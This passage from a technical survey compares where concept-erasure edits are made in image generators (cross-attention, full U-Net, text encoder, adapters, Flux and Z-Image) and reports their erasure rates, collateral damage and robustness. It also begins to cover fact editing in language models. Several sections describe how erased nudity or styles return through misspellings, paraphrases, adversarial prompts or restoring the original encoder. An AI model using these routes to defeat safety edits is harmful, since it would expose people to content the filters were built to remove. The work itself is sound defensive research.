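|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

On the sexual prompts, ESD-x removed about a third of the unsafe content and ESD-u about two thirds. Strength alone doesn't explain the gap, because ESD-u at $\eta = 1$ scored 0.16, still better than ESD-x at $\eta = 3$.

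The other rows suggest that the effect spread beyond nudity. Training on "nudity" with ESD-u also halved the score for hateful content and lowered the score for violence, while ESD-x had a smaller effect in every category. Part of these reductions probably came from removing nudity that happened to appear in those images, since an image counted as unsafe if either classifier flagged it. Still, anyone who wanted to remove only nudity would have to check what else ESD-u had changed.

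Two later groups repeated the comparison. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, used the original number of steps and learning rate, generated an image for each I2P prompt and counted the images in which a nudity detector found any exposed body part. They repeated the count at several confidence thresholds for the detector. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RASteer*, ran both variants with the official code or released weights and counted exposed body parts rather than images.

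| Measure | Before | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with exposed parts, threshold 0.3 | 16.69% | 10.25% | 5.32% |
| Images with exposed parts, threshold 0.5 | 10.91% | 5.83% | 2.36% |
| Images with exposed parts, threshold 0.8 | 2.02% | 0.68% | 0.23% |
| Exposed parts detected in all images | 612 | 274 | 113 |

The first three rows come from Bui and colleagues and the last from Wu and colleagues. In each row, ESD-u left between a third and about half as much nudity as ESD-x. The same result appears in three papers over three years, though always with the same model and the same set of prompts.

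Wu and colleagues also checked what each edit did to images generated from everyday captions in the COCO dataset. LPIPS was 0.330 after ESD-x and 0.436 after ESD-u. FID, a distance between two collections of pictures, was 15.4 for ESD-x and 20.5 for ESD-u when they compared each edited model's output with the original's. ESD-u erased more nudity but also changed these everyday images more. ESD-x was hardly local either, since the captions have nothing to do with nudity.

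In the same experiment, UCE, the closed-form method that edits only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, left 130 detections, close to ESD-u's 113. But its LPIPS on everyday captions was 0.618 and its FID 72.0, the worst of all the methods tested. UCE should have been among the narrowest methods if the location of the edit alone determined how far the change spreads. In its own paper, UCE had an LPIPS of only 0.05 on such captions after erasing one artist. The evaluations differ in their details, but a tenfold gap suggests that the target concept and the settings can matter more than whether the edit is to cross-attention or other weights.

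ESD-u's edits also appear harder to undo by changing the network's internal activations. When Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*) added concept-related activations from the original model to the edited models, erased concepts generally came back less often after ESD-u than after ESD-x.

### The cost to other objects

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-u on ten classes of objects, erasing one class per model. The classifier's accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average. Accuracy on the other nine classes, which the edit should have left alone, also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

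The loss varied a lot depending on which class was erased. Erasing the French horn cut its accuracy from 99.6% to 0.4% and accuracy on the other nine classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. When churches were erased, the model often dropped the crosses but kept the buildings, so accuracy on churches fell only to 54.2%. The other classes lost 7 points. Weak erasure and low interference went together here, which is a reason to distrust any specificity score reported without an efficacy score.

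This experiment has no ESD-x counterpart, so the 15 points are the price of ESD-u, not the extra price of ESD-u over ESD-x. A second experiment does show how much of the price depends on strength. Gandikota and colleagues took ESD-u models that had erased nudity and tested them on the same ten kinds of object:

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
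| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The trainable weights were the same in all three models. The last nine points of erasure cost almost five times as much collateral damage.

Cross-attention edits can damage other objects badly too. Bui and colleagues set a harder task, erasing five of the ten classes at once. UCE removed all five completely, but accuracy on the five classes it should have kept fell from 78.0% to 23.4%. Their own method, which also trains only cross-attention when the targets are objects, kept 55.2%. At each step it searches for the concept that the edit is currently damaging most and adds a penalty for changing it:

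$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{c_a}\; \left\|\epsilon_\theta(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_n)\right\|^2 + \lambda \left\|\epsilon_\theta(c_a) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_a)\right\|^2$$

Here $c_e$ is the concept to erase, $c_n$ is a neutral prompt such as "a photo", and $c_a$ is the other concept most affected by the erasure. When the target was a garbage truck, concepts such as "boat", "car" and "bus" were most at risk, while "a photo" barely changed. Protecting a neutral prompt therefore does little to preserve the concepts most at risk.

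The same penalty also helped outside cross-attention. To erase nudity, Bui and colleagues trained the same weights as ESD-u, so the difference in results comes from the objective. Their model showed exposed body parts in 3.64% of images, compared with 5.32% for ESD-u. It also did less damage to other output, as the FID between COCO pictures and images generated from their captions was 15.52, compared with 17.14 for ESD-u.

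### Paraphrases, titles and misspellings

The Eiffel Tower test confirms that a cross-attention edit isn't limited to the words used to make it. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase five descriptions of the tower, among them "The metallic lacework giant of Paris". When the prompt named the tower, the original model drew it in 79 of 100 pictures and the edited models in 38 on average, although the erasure training never used the words "Eiffel Tower". Erasing the name and prompting with the descriptions gave similar results.

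The change spread only partially, though, and about half of the towers still appeared. To remove the tower from every picture, someone would have to erase several phrasings or edit other weights.

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared three locations: the key and value matrices of cross-attention, the text embedding, and all the weights of the U-Net. Their method replaces the target with a broader "anchor" concept, so that a request for Grumpy Cat gives an ordinary cat. They had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 pictures from them, and then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. For the target prompt $c^*$ and the anchor prompt $c$, training minimizes

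$$\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\left\|\mathrm{sg}\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\right) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c^*, t)\right\|\right]$$

where $z_t$ is a noisy picture of an ordinary cat, $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level, and sg means that the gradient treats the first prediction as a constant. The model learns to respond to "Grumpy Cat" as it already responds to "cat". Besides Grumpy Cat, they erased Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2, and the styles of Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and Greg Rutkowski.

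Edits at all three locations worked, and they gave similar results for characters and objects. Embedding edits were slightly better than cross-attention edits at preserving surrounding concepts, such as other breeds of cat, but they were less robust to misspellings. When the name was slightly misspelled, the model with the edited embedding still drew Grumpy Cat, as the original model does, while the model with edited cross-attention didn't. A misspelling usually breaks into different tokens, which an embedding edit doesn't change, but the text encoder evidently places the misspelled prompt close enough to the original for a cross-attention edit to affect it too.

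The narrowest of the three erasure edits is also the easiest to get around. It does slightly better on neighboring concepts and fails on misspellings, probably for the same reason.

Even the cross-attention edits missed some prompts. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, the model could still produce his *Starry Night* from the painting's title, because the title contains neither his name nor any word for his style. They could fix this by erasing the title separately. They also tried changing the training data. The noisy pictures in the loss above show the anchor concept, and when they used pictures of the target concept instead, erasing Van Gogh's style also removed famous paintings. This version did slightly better on styles overall and slightly worse on characters and objects.

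Kumari and colleagues report that training the full U-Net worked best of the three locations on one task, stopping the model from copying individual training images. They chose eight images, including a film poster and a picture of a phone case, that Stable Diffusion reproduces almost exactly when given the original caption. Paraphrased captions often triggered the same copies, so they added the three worst paraphrases to the prompts to erase. On average, 60.1% of the generated images closely matched the training image before the edit, and 0.3% did afterwards. These percentages cover only full U-Net training, so it is unclear how much better it worked than editing the other two locations.

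### Whole U-Net or cross-attention only

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, approached erasure from the attention scores. Their loss is the sum of the squared shares of attention that image patches give to the target's tokens in the cross-attention layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{a \in A_t} \left\|a^{[n]}\right\|^2$$

$A_t$ is the set of attention maps at noise level $t$, and $n$ marks the positions of the target's tokens. As few as 35 training steps, which take about 30 seconds, can be enough.

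They trained either the whole U-Net or only its cross-attention layers on this loss, with the same settings apart from the number of steps. Both versions could forget a concept, but training the whole U-Net tended to make the model lose its general ability to generate images after fewer steps. When the target was broccoli, this happened before the model had finished forgetting it. The evidence is again a handful of images, with Elon Musk as the control concept.

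Training only cross-attention left a wider range between too little training and too much than training the whole U-Net did, which makes an edit less risky. It's less clear that the type of module was responsible. At the same learning rate, a step that updates every weight in the U-Net changes the network more than a step that updates a small part of it, so the whole U-Net may have just needed a lower rate.

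### The same choice when adding a concept

Researchers also have to choose which part of a model to train when they teach it something new, such as the look of a user's dog. Textual Inversion trains only the vector of a new word, while DreamBooth trains all of the U-Net. Custom Diffusion, which Kumari and colleagues used to teach Stable Diffusion the moongate, trains the cross-attention key and value weights. For personal objects, it also trains the vector of a new word.

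They chose those matrices because cross-attention weights had changed most when they trained the whole U-Net. That measurement shows where changes concentrate when all the U-Net's weights can be trained, but not how far the effects of those changes spread. Weights that start small can also show a large relative change after a modest absolute one.

Comparing the finished models gives more direct evidence. Text alignment measures how well a picture fits its prompt. KID, multiplied here by 1,000, measures the distance between generated pictures and 500 real pictures of related things, so a rise suggests that the model has become worse at generating other dogs.

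| Method | Extra pictures in training | Text alignment | KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | None | 0.670 | 22.27 |
| DreamBooth | Generated | 0.781 | 32.53 |
| Custom Diffusion | Real | 0.795 | 20.96 |
| Custom Diffusion, all U-Net weights | Real | 0.795 | 19.27 |
| Custom Diffusion | Generated | 0.791 | 34.70 |
| Custom Diffusion | None | 0.799 | 32.64 |

DreamBooth looks much more damaging than Custom Diffusion, but most of the difference in forgetting came from whether the extra pictures were real or generated, rather than from DreamBooth's larger set of trainable weights. In the last three rows, training the whole U-Net with real pictures did no more harm than training the keys and values, and Custom Diffusion with generated pictures did as badly as DreamBooth.

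Textual Inversion has the same KID as the original model because it changes none of the model's existing weights. Its pictures resembled the training photographs more closely than those of the other methods, but they followed the rest of the prompt poorly, so a request for a particular dog on a beach may produce the dog without the beach.

Location mattered slightly more when the model had to put two new concepts in one picture. Text alignment was 0.801 for joint training of the keys and values and 0.787 for training all weights. Viewers also preferred the keys-and-values version 59% of the time, both for matching the prompt and for likeness.

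### Differences the comparisons do not control

The most obvious problem in comparing ESD-x with ESD-u is that they train different numbers of weights. ESD-x trains the cross-attention weights, which are about 5% of the parameters, and ESD-u trains the rest, roughly 19 times as many. At each step, Adam moves each weight by an amount close to the learning rate, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. If the weights in both sets moved equally far, the total update in ESD-u would be about $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ times as long as in ESD-x. A longer update could explain both the stronger erasure and the greater drift in ESD-u, even if the difference between text and image features played no role.

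Bui and colleagues' explanation for the nudity result combines the location of the edit with its size. They note that implicit prompts contain no keyword for cross-attention to act on, and that each transformer block has one cross-attention module but several other modules. Gandikota and colleagues report that training other subsets of the weights outside cross-attention also erased Van Gogh's style globally, which is some evidence against size being the only cause. A proper control for size would train a random 5% of the other weights, or scale the two updates to the same length.

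Learning rates cause trouble in a different way. Gandikota and colleagues kept the rate the same for both variants, which may suit one better than the other. For their three locations, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues instead picked the rate that worked best for each:

| Weights | Learning rate | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 8 | 100 |
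| Text embedding | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 8 | 200 |
| Full U-Net | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 4 | 200 |

This is fairer to each method, but the full U-Net had a learning rate 32 times lower than cross-attention. That may be why training the full U-Net looked so harmless here and so destructive in *Forget-Me-Not*. Later papers also change a method's settings but keep its name. For example, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs ESD-x for 200 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, which is ten times the original rate for a fifth of the steps.

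Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-x on styles and ESD-u on objects, in line with each variant's strengths, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared. Nudity is the only target here with figures for both variants, and it's unusual because so many prompts imply it without naming it. The missing experiment would tune ESD-x and ESD-u until they erase the same concept equally well, then compare the damage to everything else. The figures from Wu and colleagues come closest, but ESD-u erased considerably more than ESD-x in their tests.

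It's also uncertain how far these findings apply to newer image generators, many of which no longer use a U-Net. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found that ESD-x could not effectively erase offensive text from Stable Diffusion 3's images, and *GEM* (2026) describes the choice of which weights to edit as less established for that model and for FLUX, another recent generator. *SACE* (2026) keeps both ESD-x and ESD-u for a generator that builds images scale by scale. In that generator, ESD-u trains the self-attention and MLP modules.

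## Image models edited elsewhere: text encoders, adapters and newer architectures

Cross-attention edits change how the U-Net reads the encoded prompt. An edit to the text encoder changes the encoding itself, before any layer of the U-Net reads it. If the edit shifts the encoding of a prompt $y$ from $\tau(y)$ to $\tau(y) + \delta(y)$, the keys and values in every cross-attention layer change by

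$$\Delta K = W_K\,\delta(y), \qquad \Delta V = W_V\,\delta(y)$$

The direct change depends only on the prompt, as it does with edits to the keys and values. But the encoder is a transformer, so $\delta(y)$ can depend on how several words combine. A single edit also reaches all the cross-attention layers, and every prompt passes through the edited weights, including the empty prompt that the generator uses at each step. So an encoder edit should be hard to get around by rewording, but it could do a lot of damage to other pictures if nothing protects them.

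### One objective in the U-Net and in the text encoder

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, started from the ESD objective and erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at both locations. They measured how often adversarial prompts, which an attacker has altered to get around the erasure, still produced nudity. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure the damage to ordinary pictures.

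To compute FID, an image-recognition network first turns each picture into a list of features. The features of the generated pictures have a mean $\mu_g$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_g$, and those of real photographs have $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$. Then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower is better. The unedited model already scores 16.70 on 10,000 COCO captions, so only the rise above that counts as damage.

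| Weights trained | Objective | Attacks that work | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 100% | 16.70 |
| U-Net | ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| U-Net | ESD with adversarial training | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| U-Net | AdvUnlearn | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| Text encoder | ESD | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| Text encoder | AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 19.34 |

With plain ESD, the edited encoder stopped nearly all the attacks, but the model also lost much of its ability to draw ordinary scenes (FID 59.10). Some of the apparent robustness may come from that loss, since a model that draws everything badly will produce little recognizable nudity.

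Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvUnlearn, extends ESD by training against adversarial prompts as well as the concept's name. Like Bui and colleagues' method, it also penalizes changes to the predictions for prompts that the edit should leave alone. It uses a fixed set of 243 such prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", which a language model had filtered to remove any related to the target.

The two AdvUnlearn rows give the fairest comparison of where to edit, because they use the same objective and have similar FIDs. Attacks succeeded about three times as often on the edited U-Net as on the edited encoder. The number of trained weights can't explain the encoder's advantage, because the encoder is smaller than the U-Net.

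FID doesn't measure whether a picture fits its caption, so it would stay the same if a model swapped the pictures for two captions. The CLIP score, which does measure this, fell from 0.311 to 0.290 after AdvUnlearn edited the encoder and to 0.302 after ESD edited the U-Net. The encoder edit therefore made the model somewhat worse at following prompts, as one would expect from changing how it encodes text.

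The encoder also resisted most attacks on other targets. After AdvUnlearn erased Van Gogh's style, 2% of attacks worked, compared with 36% for ESD. For churches, the figures were 6% and 60%. But these rates depend on the attack, and a stronger one succeeded 39.44% of the time for nudity and 28% for Van Gogh.

### Attention, MLPs and depth within the encoder

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder has twelve blocks, each with self-attention and an MLP. Zhang and colleagues found that training only the first few blocks gave little protection against attacks meant to make the model generate nudity, and that robustness grew as they trained more blocks. For objects and styles, training the first block was enough.

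Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, compared training the text encoder's attention layers with training its MLPs. Their method takes four real pictures of the concept to be erased and trains the encoder to make the U-Net's noise predictions worse on them. Training stops after four or five passes, which take seven or eight seconds. The model still drew Snoopy when they trained only the self-attention of the first block. Training only the MLPs removed Snoopy by the end of the fifth pass, and also training the last self-attention layer removed him sooner. They conclude that the encoder stores knowledge mainly in its MLPs.

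The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. It uses sample pictures of a single character, and it compares training the attention module in one block with training the MLPs in all twelve. Each MLP in this encoder has twice as many weights as the attention module in the same block, so the MLP version had 24 times as many trained weights.

An earlier method, Diff-QuickFix, also erases concepts by changing the encoder's first attention layer. It edits only the layer's output projection, in closed form, because causal tracing had suggested that the encoder stores visual attributes in that layer. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, tested it on a benchmark of painting styles and objects. The erased style was missing from 96.4% of the pictures that should have shown it, and the erased object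 from 94.0%. Fuchi and Takagi had trained the same matrix without success, probably because their short training changed it too little.

Diff-QuickFix did worse on nudity. It cut the share of pictures with nudity from 24.81% to 7.09% on 931 I2P prompts, but the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273. Lee and colleagues suggest that nudity is more abstract and that the encoder builds it from several cues in the prompt. Early in the encoder, the vectors represent features that many concepts share, and only the later blocks combine them into a particular meaning.

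Their own method, HiRM, therefore separates the weights it changes from the place where it measures success. It trains only the first block, with parameters $\theta_1$, but defines the loss on the vectors $h_t^{(L)}$ in the last block:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|h_t^{(L)} - c\,\hat r_t\right\|^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of token positions, $\hat r_t$ is a random direction of length one and $c$ sets how far to push. A second version replaces the random target with the encoding of a broader concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. For nudity, which has no obvious broader concept, it uses the encoding of a nude prompt minus a vector that represents nudity.

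Lee and colleagues then kept the trained weights fixed at the first block and varied only where they set the target:

| Location of the target | Pictures with nudity | CLIP score on everyday captions | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.81% | 31.0 | – |
| First block, MLP output | 0.75% | 18.7 | 0.60 |
| Third block, attention output | 1.72% | 27.2 | 0.34 |
| Last block, attention output | 2.47% | 30.1 | 0.24 |
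| Last block, MLP output | 13.10% | 30.0 | 0.25 |

The first-block target ruined the model, while the last-block attention target removed almost as much nudity with little other damage. Both edits could change exactly the same weights, so nobody could have predicted how broadly each would change behavior from the trainable weights alone. With a loss on the last block, training can find changes that matter only once the later blocks have combined the cues, whereas a loss on the first block pushes the shared pieces themselves in a random direction.

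HiRM, which was trained without protected prompts, was also fairly specific on the benchmark of styles and objects. After the version with broader concepts erased an object, a classifier still recognized other objects in 97.8% of the pictures that should have shown them, compared with 55.8% for ESD.

### Moving an edited encoder to another generator

Many generators share a text encoder, so an edited one can replace the original in a model that the editor never trained. Zhang and colleagues moved their AdvUnlearn encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to three relatives:

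| Generator | Attacks that work, original encoder | Attacks that work, edited encoder | FID before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86, 19.27 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63, 24.47 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01, 27.40 |

The edit worked as well in Stable Diffusion 1.5 as in the model it came from, but it lost much of its effect in the two generators that differ more from that model. A U-Net trained to respond differently to the same encodings can evidently still generate nudity from encodings that no longer produce it in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

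Lee and colleagues also tried their edited encoder in Flux, a less similar model. Flux reads the prompt through two encoders, CLIP and T5, and they replaced only CLIP. On three sets of adversarial prompts, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 87–88% to 38–44%, while the CLIP score on everyday captions stayed at 0.308. With Diff-QuickFix's encoder, the share was 52–64%. With the concept-ablation method of Kumari and colleagues, retrained on Flux itself, it was 6–12%, and the CLIP score was 0.302. The unedited T5 encoder probably limits the swap's effect, since it still passes on the whole prompt.

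Encoder edits also combine well with edits to the rest of the model. EraseAnything, which trains Flux's image-generating transformer, left 29.47% on one of these sets when used alone and 3.16% when combined with HiRM's encoder. The CLIP score didn't change.

The ease of swapping encoders is a drawback for safety. The U-Net still has its original weights, so anyone who can load the model's files can undo the erasure by putting the public encoder back.

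### Adapters placed after cross-attention

Another option is to leave all the original weights unchanged and add small trainable modules to the U-Net. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) puts one after each cross-attention layer. Together, the modules have 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net. Each module takes the layer's output, which already combines image features with information from the prompt, and adds a correction to it.

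Huang and colleagues chose this position because they expect edits to keys and values to miss rewordings. A model edited to stop drawing cars may still draw one when the prompt asks for a jeep, whereas an adapter that takes image features as input could in principle respond to the vehicle itself.

Nothing in the design switches the adapter on or off. It runs for every prompt, and training has to teach it to add almost nothing when the concept is absent. To encourage this, Huang and colleagues mark the region $M$ of the picture where cross-attention to the concept's words is above a threshold, and penalize corrections $o^l$ outside it:

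$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\|o^l \odot (1 - M)\right\|^2$$

Here $l$ runs over the $L$ layers, and the mask is resized to fit each one. The mask is used only during training. Receler also trains the adapters with the ESD objective and with adversarial prompts that it generates as training proceeds.

The test erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and dogs, one at a time. When the prompt named the erased class, a detector found it in 17.1% of pictures after either ESD or UCE, and in 14.9% after Receler. When the prompt paraphrased the class, for example by describing a stealth bomber without using the word "airplane", the rates were 39.9% for ESD, 42.4% for UCE and 17.6% for Receler. Cars were an exception, and still appeared in 62.0% of the pictures from paraphrases. Receler also preserved the other nine classes slightly better than UCE (82.1% against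 81.6%) and clearly better than ESD (75.9%).

The adapter's position explains only a small part of this:

| What Huang and colleagues trained | Erased class, paraphrased prompts | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model, ESD objective | 39.4% | 75.2% |
| Adapters, same objective | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Adapters with the mask | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Adapters with adversarial prompts | 20.9% | 76.2% |
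| Adapters with both | 17.6% | 82.1% |

Editing the adapters instead of the whole model accounts for 4.5 of the 21.8 points gained on paraphrases. The rest comes from the mask and the adversarial prompts, which could also help at other locations. Adversarial prompts alone made the edit reach more paraphrases but slightly harmed the other classes. Combining them with the mask gave the best results on both paraphrases and other classes.

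SPM, short for Semi-Permeable Membrane, also adds small adapters to the U-Net, but it scales each adapter's effect by how closely the prompt matches the erased concept, which makes it very specific. When Fuchi and Takagi used it to erase the Eiffel Tower, the CLIP score for the tower fell from 0.256 to 0.190, while the score for the similar-looking Tokyo Tower fell only from 0.283 to 0.277. ESD-x cut the Tokyo Tower's score to 0.177.

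The tradeoff is that SPM is less robust to attacks. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 88% of attacks brought back Van Gogh's style and 94% brought back churches. This is expected, because the adapter's strength depends on the prompt, and a prompt that looks unrelated to the concept leaves it nearly off.

### Why the cross-attention rule does not carry over

Flux and Z-Image, two newer generators, have no U-Net and no cross-attention. They put text tokens and image tokens (vectors for patches of the picture) into one sequence and run self-attention over all of it. The attention scores then fall into four blocks:

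$$\begin{pmatrix} Q_{\text{img}}K_{\text{img}}^\top & Q_{\text{img}}K_{\text{txt}}^\top \\ Q_{\text{txt}}K_{\text{img}}^\top & Q_{\text{txt}}K_{\text{txt}}^\top \end{pmatrix}$$

In the upper right block, image tokens attend to text tokens, as in cross-attention. In the lower left block, text tokens attend to image tokens, which never happens in Stable Diffusion. After the first layer, the text tokens carry information about the image, so even a matrix that processes only text tokens no longer receives a fixed encoding of the prompt. The effect of an edit can therefore vary with the starting noise and the denoising step.

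How serious this is depends on which matrices the two kinds of token share. Flux begins with dual-stream blocks, where text and image tokens have separate query, key and value matrices, and continues with single-stream blocks, where they share them. Z-Image is single-stream throughout. If an edit adds $D$ to a shared key matrix, then with tokens as rows

$$\Delta K_{\text{txt}} = H_{\text{txt}}D, \qquad \Delta K_{\text{img}} = H_{\text{img}}D$$

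An edit meant for one word therefore changes the keys of every patch in every picture, unless $D$ maps all the directions that image tokens use to zero.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, describe another obstacle in Flux, its T5 encoder. Several older methods pick anchor or protected concepts by the similarity of their encodings, but Fan and colleagues found that the words closest to "nude" in T5's features were "lean", "deer" and "girl". They use a language model to choose the concepts to protect instead, and a dictionary tool to find synonyms of the target.

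Fan and colleagues first tried a shortcut that changes no weights, as did Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) in *Z-Erase*. They located the target word in the prompt and zeroed all attention to its position. The concept disappeared, but it came back when the prompt misspelled the word. An edit tied to a token's position is even narrower than an edit to its embedding.

### What the newer methods update

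EraseAnything++ trains LoRA adapters on the text-side query and key projections in Flux's dual-stream blocks. The new keys can make image tokens attend less to "nude", and the new queries change which tokens the text tokens attend to. The value matrices are unchanged, so the edit doesn't directly change what a text token contributes to the tokens that still attend to it.

Z-Erase deals with shared matrices. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned these directly in Z-Image, the model produced noise, whichever layers they chose. Their solution applies the update $\Delta W$ to text tokens only:

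$$H' = HW + S_T H\,\Delta W$$

$S_T$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for text tokens and zeros for image tokens, so text tokens use $W + \Delta W$ and image tokens use $W$. This recreates the separation in Flux's dual-stream blocks, but the user can't merge the adapter into $W$ after training, as they could with an ordinary LoRA.

The two methods share most of their training objective. An erasure loss $\mathcal{L}_e$ adapts ESD to these models and adds a penalty on attention to the target's tokens, while a preservation loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ keeps predictions for other concepts stable. Instead of giving the two losses fixed weights, training steps against the direction

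$$d = \nabla\mathcal{L}_e + \lambda\nabla\mathcal{L}_p, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{-\nabla\mathcal{L}_p\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_e - \varepsilon}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_p\|^2}\right)$$

As long as erasure harms preservation by less than the tolerance $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ is zero and the step follows the erasure gradient alone. Beyond that point, the second term limits the harm. (In practice both methods approximate $\lambda$ from the change in the preservation loss, which saves a second gradient computation.)

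### Erasure and preservation on Flux and Z-Image

Both papers counted detections of nudity over the I2P prompts and measured FID on 10,000 COCO captions:

| Method | Flux: detections | Flux: FID | Z-Image: detections | Z-Image: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 605 | 21.32 | 649 | 26.33 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 23.08 | 381 | 31.44 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 22.48 | 362 | 31.96 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 157 | 38.38 |
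| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 | 294 | 26.63 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.67 | – | – |
| Z-Erase | – | – | 161 | 26.46 |

UCE removed the most nudity and did the most damage on both models. The two new methods removed nearly as much nudity and left FID almost unchanged. But the table gives little evidence about how the location of an edit affects the result. These models have no cross-attention for ESD-x to train or ESD-u to leave out, so the two methods can't divide the weights as they did in Stable Diffusion. On Z-Image, all the fine-tuned methods also run inside Z-Erase's text-only framework, because they would otherwise produce noise.

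Within each method, the results varied with the objective and the training data. When Jiang and colleagues added the preservation loss to the training of the same adapters, detections rose from 148 to 161 and FID fell from 30.04 to 26.46. On Flux, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.20 lowered detections from 236 to 160 and raised FID from 21.43 to 22.83. When Fan and colleagues removed synonyms of the target from the training data, detections rose from 182 to 251 and FID stayed at about 21.7.

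The synonyms probably also help explain how well EraseAnything++ generalizes. After it erased objects such as a soccer ball, its CLIP-based score was 12.4 for prompts that named the object and 18.6 for prompts that used synonyms. UCE also scored 12.4 for the name, but 27.5 for synonyms.

Results against adversarial attacks are weaker. In Fan and colleagues' figures, EraseAnything++ has the lowest attack success rate on only one of four benchmarks, where 68.80% of attacks still worked, although they write that it has the lowest rate on all of them. On another benchmark, 22.93% of attacks worked against EraseAnything++, compared with 11.01% against ESD-x. Jiang and colleagues report that after Z-Erase, adversarial prompts produced nudity in 24.91% of cases on one test and 42.81% on a harder one, down from 92.63% and 96.84%.

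Z-Erase's edits to celebrities also spread beyond their targets. Jiang and colleagues erased 50 celebrities and tested 50 others that the edit should not have affected. The CLIP-based score fell from 33.91 to 23.52 for the erased group and from 32.24 to 28.34 for the others, so the unintended drop was more than a third as large as the intended one.

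## Editing facts in language models: attention against MLP weights

On mathematical grounds, the MLP is a better place than attention to edit facts in a language model, because the vector that enters the MLP's down projection at the end of a subject's name changes little between paraphrases. Researchers have tested this since 2021, first with one fact at a time and later with thousands at once.

### Early tests on single facts

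De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, edited two small models, a BERT model that classifies statements as true or false and a BART model that answers questions. For each fine-tuning edit, they took up to 100 gradient steps on a single example, stopping once the model gave the new answer. They trained either all the layers or only the best single layer, which was the first layer in both models.

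| Task | Weights trained | Efficacy | Generalization | Other predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | First layer | 100.0% | 42.2% | 99.4% |
| Fact-checking | All layers | 100.0% | 95.6% | 87.0% |
| Question answering | First layer | 98.7% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| Question answering | All layers | 100.0% | 97.8% | 67.6% |

In fact-checking, editing the first layer corrected the model's verdict on the trained statement but left the old verdict on more than half of its paraphrases. De Cao and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning overfits to specific inputs. But in question answering, the same procedure carried the edit over to about 90% of paraphrases, so editing one layer doesn't always fail this way.

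The stopping rule may explain the gap. Training ended as soon as the verdict flipped, which could leave the new verdict just above 50% for the trained wording and just below it for a paraphrase. De Cao and colleagues note that a true-or-false model's probabilities can shift a lot without changing its verdict, whereas a small shift can change the top answer of a model that generates text.

Their own editor is a second neural network, trained to turn a requested edit into changes to the first model's weights. It can change any layer, and a constraint limits the side effects. In one version, the constraint applies to the edited model's probabilities on other inputs $x'$:

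$$\sum_{x'} \sum_{c} p_\theta(c \mid x') \log \frac{p_\theta(c \mid x')}{p_{\theta'}(c \mid x')} \le m$$

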